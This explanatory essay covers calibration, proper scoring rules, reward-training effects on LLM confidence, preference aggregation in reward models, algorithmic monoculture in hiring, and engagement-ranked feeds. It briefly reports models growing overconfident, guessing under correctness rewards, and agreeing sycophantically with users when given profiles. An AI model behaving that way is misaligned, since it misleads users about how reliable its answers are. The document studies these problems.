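The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 of them (75 per cent) right. It gives another 40 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 (60 per cent) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

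Calibration alone is not enough. Kalai and colleagues note that a model is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong and always states 0 per cent confidence. Calibration also concerns a model's doubt about its answers, not about whether its objective is the right one.

To train a model to report its confidence honestly, one needs a proper scoring rule, which is a score that gives the best average result to someone who states the true probability. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right:

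- stating 0.6 gives 0.6 × (0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.6)² = 0.24
- stating 0.9 gives 0.6 × (0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.9)² = 0.33
- stating 1.0 gives 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

The gap between the stated probability and the outcome has to be squared, because the plain gap would reward exaggeration. For an event with a probability of 0.6, stating 0.6 would give an average penalty of 0.48, while stating 1.0 would give only 0.40.

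### What reward training does to calibration

Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Rewards for correct or popular answers are not proper scoring rules. The best-known evidence that this matters is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's two charts.

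The pressure that made a chatbot tell the same bedtime story every night can also explain this change. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, and is calibrated, so these are also the chances that each answer is right. Reward training then pushes the probability that the model gives A towards 1, although A is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

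More recent measurements show the same pattern, mostly in small models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation and was significantly miscalibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) follows the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B through training that rewards only correct mathematics. The model's average confidence rose, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. This is a modest change on a single competition exam, though the researchers sampled eight answers to each question.

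These studies mostly use the model's internal probabilities, but users see only its words, which can express a different level of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that the confidence models trained on human feedback expressed in words was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Human feedback may also distort the wording, because it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

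### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

Damani and colleagues tried putting the missing attribute into the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, the average reward works out at p². An answer with a 60 per cent chance earns 0.36, and one with a 50 per cent chance earns 0.25, so the model still does best to give its most likely answer. Claiming certainty about the first answer would cut its reward to 0.2.

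With the Brier term alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state 0 per cent confidence and achieve a perfect score. Replacing the Brier term in the combined reward with the logarithmic score would again favour the absurd answer. If the model states its confidence honestly for the 60 per cent answer, the logarithmic score averages about −0.67, which brings the total reward to about −0.07, while the absurd answer earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

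They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
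|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error on the training task fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as its accuracy rose. It also got 37% of the questions wrong, so an error of 0.37 is what one would see if it claimed to be certain every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration got worse.

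The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since merely prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the trained model's average error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers. In a separate experiment on mathematics, first showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

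Later papers disagree about whether improving calibration makes a model less accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods made Qwen3-8B less accurate, and proposes training reasoning and confidence separately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports gains in both calibration and accuracy on mathematics and programming when the model's confidence comes from a direct numerical readout instead of text. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) also reports gains in both, including on a multi-step agent task. Each paper promotes its own method, so the safest conclusion is that the loss of accuracy is avoidable in some settings.

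*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a practical obstacle to this kind of training, which is that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If it nearly always writes 95 per cent, it has few chances to learn that 40 per cent would have scored higher.

### Do people want an uncertain machine?

In an opinion essay on ScienceAlert, Xing argues that better scoring will not solve the problem, because users want confident answers to any question and estimating a model's uncertainty takes extra computing. On this view, the business incentives behind consumer AI favour guessing, no matter what the benchmarks measure.

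The point about computing is partly right. The safeguard on SimpleQA needed two answers and a comparison for every question. But the model that Damani and colleagues trained used only 113 tokens per answer when it stated its confidence without a written analysis, compared with 249 with the full analysis and 92 for the ordinary model. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09.

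Xing argues, without a study of users, that many people would abandon a consumer chatbot that kept declining to answer. He may well be right, but a hospital has different priorities because it has to deal with the consequences of a wrong dose. Even in the consumer market, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which left most SimpleQA questions unanswered. If users do reward false confidence, user satisfaction is another proxy metric that doesn't measure whether answers are true, and a company that optimises it will get more guessing.

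Xing's objection has more force against systems that abstain too readily. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it answered a further 62 per cent of the questions and got about one in eleven of those extra questions right. Abstaining had therefore prevented about ten errors for every correct answer lost. That trade-off is good for questions about drug doses but poor for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does little harm.

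*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives "I don't know" the same full point as a correct answer. By the threshold rule, a model that maximised this reward alone would never answer unless it was certain. In practice, a penalty for moving away from the original model limited this effect. Qwen3-8B ended up abstaining on 55 per cent of one set of questions. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22 to 40 per cent, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce errors considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

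Penalising errors can also lead a model to answer almost nothing. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 200 questions and a 20 per cent chance on each of another 800, and that a correct answer earns 1 point while an error loses 1. On average, answering everything scores −300, abstaining from everything scores 0, and answering only the 200 scores 180. Early in training, answering less often across all the questions improves the score, even if the model has not yet learned to tell the two groups apart. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* shows mathematically how the model can then get stuck. As the probability of answering approaches zero, so does the effect of each training step on that probability, and the penalty that should pull the model back towards its original behaviour also fades. Recovery is possible but can take extremely long, and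 in the meantime the model withholds the roughly 190 correct answers it could have given to the first 200 questions.

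## What is lost when one objective serves every person and situation?

The safe dose of a drug can depend on the patient's age, weight and kidney function, so a chatbot that has full information about the drug but none about the patient cannot give one dose that suits everybody. Developers have a similar problem when they train a reward model, because they usually pool many people's judgements without recording the reasons for them.

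Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgement but that the reward model never receives, such as the person's income or how they understood the instructions. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help American school pupils apply to college. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most of the company's customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. These customers benefit slightly, while poorer pupils may never find out how they could afford college.

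### How comparisons become votes

Suppose 70 per cent of users gain 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot gives answer X instead of answer Y, and the other 30 per cent lose 10. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, X wins 70 per cent of comparisons. Its average effect is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3

A standard reward model gives each answer a reward r and assumes that people prefer X to Y with probability

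e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

If 70 per cent of people choose answer X over answer Y, the reward for X has to exceed the reward for Y by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to match that share. Training on these rewards then pushes the chatbot towards X. The gap would be the same whether the minority lost 1,000 units or 0.1 by getting X instead of Y, because each comparison records which answer a person chose but not how much it mattered to them.

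Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs.

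The Borda count can even overrule a majority. Suppose 100 users rank three answers to the same question as follows:

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Short | Detailed | Rambling |
| 30 | Detailed | Rambling | Short |
| 10 | Rambling | Detailed | Short |

The short answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons against each of the others. The detailed answer wins 40 per cent against the short one and 90 per cent against the rambling one, an average of 65 per cent. The reward model therefore scores the detailed answer higher, although most users prefer the short one. The short answer may also be far better on average. If the users who prefer it value their first, second and third choices at 10, 1 and 0, and everyone else values theirs at 2, 1 and 0, the short answer is worth 6 on average and the detailed one 1.3.

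The detailed answer comes first only because the comparison includes the rambling one, which it beats. This also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 users said they preferred the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 35 per cent and the short answer would win.

Ordinary preference learning ranks answers by average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. It is most likely to fail when a few answers matter enormously to some people and hardly at all to others, as with the grant. But giving little weight to strong feelings is not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

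### Can comparisons show how much people care?

If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, and the first example shows why. If each person in the minority lost 0.1 instead of 10, the average effect of X would change from −2.3 to +0.67, but the comparisons would be the same.

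Real people are less consistent, which helps. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that people choose almost at random when they hardly care and more reliably when they care a lot. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing X over Y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

Here the gap is how much better X is for that person, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. This β is unrelated to the one in the penalty on reward training. Dividing the first example's numbers by ten fits them into this range, so the majority gains 0.1 and the minority loses 1. With β = 5, people in the majority choose X 62 per cent of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. X then wins 44 per cent of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores Y higher. With β = 50, the majority chooses X 99 per cent of the time,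 X wins 70 per cent of all comparisons, and the reward model again wrongly scores X higher.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, which is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a training method achieves, in the worst case. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, so at β = 5 users may get only about 40 per cent of the average utility they could have had. The worst-case distortion of ordinary reward training is at least about twice as high, and it grows exponentially with β when developers also limit how far the model can move from its reference version.

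An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the β/2 limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. The limit describes the worst case, so it does not indicate how much a typical chatbot's users lose. Nash learning would still choose X in the original example, where X wins 70 per cent of the comparisons.

### Detecting disagreement

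Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts an average score and a variance for each answer. A high variance suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the data. For a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance between answers' average scores / (that variance + average variance within answers)

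An r² of 1 means that hidden context has no effect, and a low value means that it has a large one.

The researchers tested this on comparisons published by Anthropic. In half of them, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. A model trained only on the first half had an r² of 0.89, and a model trained only on the second had 0.77. When the researchers combined the halves without saying which was which, r² fell to 0.53, which showed that the method had detected the mix of two standards.

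The extra information can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. Judging answers by the bottom of their predicted range reduced this to 20 per cent in one version and 13 per cent in another, while accuracy in recognising helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Without this method, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 30 and 32 per cent. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

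The method has the same limit as any other that relies on comparisons. It can flag an answer that divides people, but someone still has to find out who would lose from it and how much.

### Different answers for different people

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to make AI systems reflect the variety in people's preferences instead of averaging them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and finds three aims. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot describes the range of views. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective that the user specifies, such as a Buddhist's. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the proportions of views in a population, so if 20 per cent of people think eating meat is wrong, about 20 per cent of its answers agree. These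 aims can conflict, and a developer also has to choose whose views to represent.

Another approach adjusts the training. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation to allow for preferences of different strengths. It raised overall performance by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, while preserving the preferences of subgroups. It helped most where preferences seemed to vary most, which fits the theory. The method was tested on two open models, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

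The most direct solution is to find out who is asking. In the first example, a chatbot that gave X to the 70 per cent and Y to everyone else would gain an average of 0.7 per person over giving everyone Y. If it misjudged one person in ten in each group, the gain would fall to 0.33. Above an error rate of about 19 per cent, personalisation would be worse than giving everyone Y, because each mistake about the minority does ten times as much harm as a mistake about the majority.

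Personalisation can also encourage sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users when it should not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested. Relevant earlier conversation without a profile raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 percentage points. A long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the profile's effect but did not remove it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though information about users did not have this effect on GPT 5.1.

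A second risk is that people see fewer views that challenge their own. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Sharma and colleagues that personalised models increase selective exposure, the tendency to seek information that fits one's existing views. Giving each user a separate objective avoids averaging across users, but each user's approval is still a proxy, and someone may approve of an answer because it flatters them.

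### One algorithm and five employers

An objective reaches even more people when many institutions use the same algorithm. Suppose five employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If their decisions are independent, the share of applicants whom all five reject is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent. If they all use the same algorithm, it is 20 per cent. The table also covers employers who share a smaller number of independent algorithms:

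| Different algorithms among the five employers | Share rejected everywhere | People per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032% | 32 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 160 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 800 |
| 2 | 4% | 4,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 20,000 |

In every row, the average applicant receives one rejection. With independent decisions, 67 per cent of applicants receive at least one rejection, but nearly all of them also get an interview offer. With a shared algorithm, 80 per cent are never rejected and 20 per cent are rejected by everyone. Since most people need only one job, a fifth rejection, which leaves an applicant with no interviews, does far more harm than a first.

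Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many institutions on the same or similar algorithms. It may lead to outcome homogenisation, in which the same people keep getting the same decision. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced this hypothesis and argued that shared components, such as training data, could produce the effect even when institutions use different models.

The calculation assumes that screening uses a fixed pass mark. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) instead considers firms that rank candidates and hire the best one still available. The strongest candidates leave the pool as they are hired, so someone rejected by one firm can still get a job at another. If five firms have one vacancy each, five people get jobs however the firms rank candidates. A shared ranking can still affect which five people are hired and whether they are the best suited to the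 jobs.

### How a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

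A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cal, are worth 10, 6 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator usually ranks them correctly but sometimes overlooks Ana and ranks them Ben, Cal, Ana. Human evaluators make this mistake 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and the algorithm makes it only 5 per cent of the time. The average value of each firm's hire is then:

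| Choice of ranking | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 8.25 | 7.65 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.75 | 7.75 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. If the shared algorithm overlooks Ana, both firms miss her and one of them hires Cal. With separate human evaluators, one firm would probably notice her even if the other did not.

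Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two competing firms can both choose a hiring algorithm that is more accurate than their human evaluators, yet end up worse off than if both had used the evaluators. Such an algorithm exists, however good the evaluators are, if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either must be better on average than the second. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

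The harm from sharing a ranking depends on the kind of mistake evaluators make. Suppose they never overlook Ana but sometimes put Cal first, ahead of Ana and Ben. With an error rate of 20 per cent, two independent evaluators produce hires worth 13.84 in total, while two firms sharing one equally accurate ranking get 14.8, because when the shared ranking puts Cal first, only one firm can hire Cal and the other gets Ana. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise find that sharing has no effect under some patterns of error and helps under others. Sharing can also help if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the first example, it beats independent human evaluators once the algorithm's error rate is below 4 per cent.

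The losses can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the hires were worth about 4 per cent less in total, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct cases where a positive total becomes negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But overall welfare in these models is the quality of the people hired, so it reveals little about how someone fares when every firm rejects them.

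### Evidence from hiring

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from other players. It usually reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one set of results could affect many applications.

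On average, the models recommended against 41.8 per cent of applicants for a job, and employers typically rejected those people. Among applicants for four jobs, 10 per cent failed the screening for all four. If each job had independently rejected 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have failed all four. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that allows for differences between jobs, and the actual rate of failing every screening exceeded it for every number of applications. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms.

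The study is strong evidence that one company's models tend to reject the same people, but it cannot show how many of those rejections were mistakes, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability. Accurate employers would also all reject someone unsuited to the work. Repeated rejection was rare in absolute terms, partly because 84 per cent of applicants applied only once. Among those who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent failed every screening, or about 21 people out of 522.

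Applying more widely would have helped, because when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But in a more realistic simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of failing every screening below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Employers that use different language models can still reject the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that each pick a language model at random and consider only the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms and independent rankings, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would be rejected by every firm. With language models, around 20 per cent were, and the share was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company. Some of those applicants may have been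 poor fits for every job.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement between models. They gave ten open models from different companies pairs of invented applicants for the same job and asked which one to call for an interview. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. The base versions of the models shut out 5.6 per cent of applicants, and the post-trained versions shut out 17.3 per cent.

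Most of the increase in agreement seems to come from the models making better use of applicants' qualifications. Skills, job titles and degree subjects explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in the trained models' decisions, up from 9.3 per cent. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. The trained models shut out 20.1 per cent of the older group and 14.5 per cent of the younger one. In one family of models where the researchers could examine each training stage, the stage that most improved the use of qualifications also introduced the age bias.

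The profiles were short and artificial, and one applicant in each pair had to be rejected, so the percentages do not predict rejection rates in real hiring. The comparison between older and younger applicants is more reliable because their profiles differed only in name and graduation date.

### The case for a common rule

A common rule treats like cases alike. If five recruiters disagree about the same application, some of them must be wrong, and an applicant's success depends partly on who happened to read it. Independent errors give applicants more chances, including those who are unsuitable. Hardly anyone would want five examiners to apply different standards in drivers' eyesight tests, so that a person who failed with one could pass with another.

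A common algorithm is also easier to check. Bommasani and colleagues could test what would have happened if the same people had applied for hundreds of other jobs, because the software always gives the same result for the same input. Recruiters given the same task would get tired or remember their earlier answers. When an audit finds a fault in the algorithm, one correction can fix it for every employer, whereas a prejudice spread across hundreds of recruiters is much harder to find and remove.

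However, an audit can go wrong in the same way as the reward model, by averaging over situations that differ. American guidelines call for scrutiny when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all pymetrics jobs, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, 10.6 per cent of the jobs with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those jobs. Bone and colleagues add that regulators need to compare employers' systems with one another, since an employer that audits only its own algorithm cannot tell whether the people it rejects could be accepted elsewhere.

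## What happens when feeds are ranked for engagement?

Social media feeds can still treat users alike even though each user sees a different list of posts, because the software usually orders every list by the same kind of score, which predicts how much the user will engage with each post. This score relies on revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want), which may be quite different from their stated preferences (what they say they want).

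Critics of engagement ranking often claim that it changes what people see, that people dislike the result, and that it changes their attitudes or well-being. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed could show far more angry posts without making anyone angrier in the long run, and people could dislike a feed that doesn't change their opinions.

### From predictions to a score

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe how Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in April 2023. For each tweet, the software predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting it, replying to it, watching its video or lingering on it for at least two minutes. To get a single score, a feed of this kind multiplies each predicted probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

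score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

The weights a feed's algorithm gives to predicted actions can matter as much as the predictions themselves. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

Suppose the feed has to rank two posts for one user: a friend's holiday photo and an attack on her party by a politician she can't stand. The table shows each post's score per 100 views, based only on likes and replies, with a like given a weight of 1.

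| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2 | 15.4 |
| Politician's attack | 1% | 2% | 3 | 55 |

If a reply counts for more than five likes, the feed ranks the politician's post first. The score doesn't depend on why she would reply, so a furious answer adds as much as a friendly one.

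X has apparently changed this since. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes an August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirming that the ranking had once favoured replies. He wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more "ragebait", and that a month earlier X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. With the 2023 weights, this multiplier would raise the photo's score from 15.4 to 91 and put it first. The reduction in ragebait is the company's own figure, so it deserves some caution. The boost also doesn't separate friendly replies from angry ones. It uses friendship as another proxy, on the assumption that people quarrel less with their friends.

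### How YouTube and Facebook tried to fix their metrics

YouTube had a similar problem with ranking by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to rank videos by watch time instead. Suppose 10 per cent of people click on a video with a sensational title but leave after 30 seconds, while 4 per cent click on a plainer one and watch for six minutes. The sensational video gets more clicks, but it averages only 3 seconds of viewing each time YouTube displays it, compared with 14.4 seconds for the plainer one.

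Watch time was a better metric than clicks, but it can still favour a twenty-minute video over a three-minute one that answers a question just as well. YouTube later added surveys of viewer satisfaction. Many people suspected that its recommendations were leading viewers to extreme political channels. Milli and colleagues point out that later studies found viewers often reached these channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so the viewers' own demand may be part of the explanation.

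Facebook announced in January 2018 that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", to encourage conversation between friends and family and reduce passive scrolling. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the new score gave one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and up to 30 for a substantial comment. A long exchange of comments earned points whether a family was celebrating a birth or strangers were arguing about immigration. The company's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged in response.

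Both changes were sensible, since each company had noticed something its old metric left out and found a measurable sign of it. But that sign also appeared when the thing itself was absent, and people who made content for a living soon had a reason to produce the sign.

### Does the ranking change what people see?

Angry posts might be common in a feed because users follow angry people. To rule this out, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from the user's engagement feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order.

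The table gives the differences in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
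| Readers' view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in authors' anger was 0.75. A reader's politics may affect how angry a tweet seems, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets and got similar results.

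This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking made feeds angrier and more partisan than they would have been from users' choices of accounts alone. The evidence covers only one moment, and the volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The true effect could also be larger, because people may have already learned to write tweets that rank well. Those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too, so the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

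Ranking also changes feeds in ways that have little to do with anger. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would have seen in each type of feed in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Between the chronological and algorithmic feeds, the share of posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42 to 52 per cent and the share from political activists from 21 to 27 per cent, while the share from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent. The share of political content rose only from 46 to 50 per cent.

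A chronological feed is a useful baseline but not a neutral one, because it favours accounts that post often, probably including many news organisations. X's algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Comparing the two feeds therefore measures the effect of X's whole ranking system, and the weights on likes and replies account for only part of that effect.

### Do people dislike the result?

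Overall, the users in Milli's study slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed. They liked its political tweets slightly less than those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the problem was worst in politics. Twitter's own experiments had also found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

Personalised ranking can do people a lot of good. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. The Netflix experiment likewise found that a better recommender slightly increased viewing and spread it across more titles. But a purchase is stronger evidence of value than a reply, because people often reply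 to a post to complain about it.

Epstein and colleagues examined which kinds of engagement reflect what people value. They recruited 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

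Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those expressed in posts from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values. The correlation with the values that the ranking amplified was −0.15. The ranking promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The correlation with the amplified values was clearly negative for Democrats (−0.23) and slightly negative for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

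The users' own behaviour offers a possible explanation. Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after the feed was collected, and compared their values with those in the posts they engaged with:

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly reposted and liked what they agreed with, but Democrats in particular replied to posts that went against their values. If X gives replies a large weight, arguing with a post could bring the user more posts like it, and more arguments. Bier's account fits this explanation, but the study provides only thin support for it. Of the 961 acts of engagement it recorded from 149 people, only about 65 (6.8 per cent) were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

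If this is right, learning from behaviour is less of a problem than giving so much weight to the behaviour that least reflects what people value. A feed could still rely on revealed preferences and do better by giving more weight to reposts and less to replies.

### Why not rank by what people say they want?

Milli and colleagues used the tweets they had already collected to test a third feed, based on what users said they wanted. Users had been asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, and had answered yes, no or indifferent. From the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, the researchers took the ten with the best answers and treated them as the third feed. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and made readers happier.

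However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's feed has one tweet insulting Democrats and another insulting Republicans, and she says she wants to see only the second. Ranking by her answers halves the number of insults, but the one left is aimed at her opponents. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the feed ranked by readers' answers and the engagement feed in how readers felt about either political side.

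The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents. The results also depended on how ties were broken. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers first ordered tied tweets at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility, the feed had far fewer hostile tweets and no increase in the share from the reader's own side.

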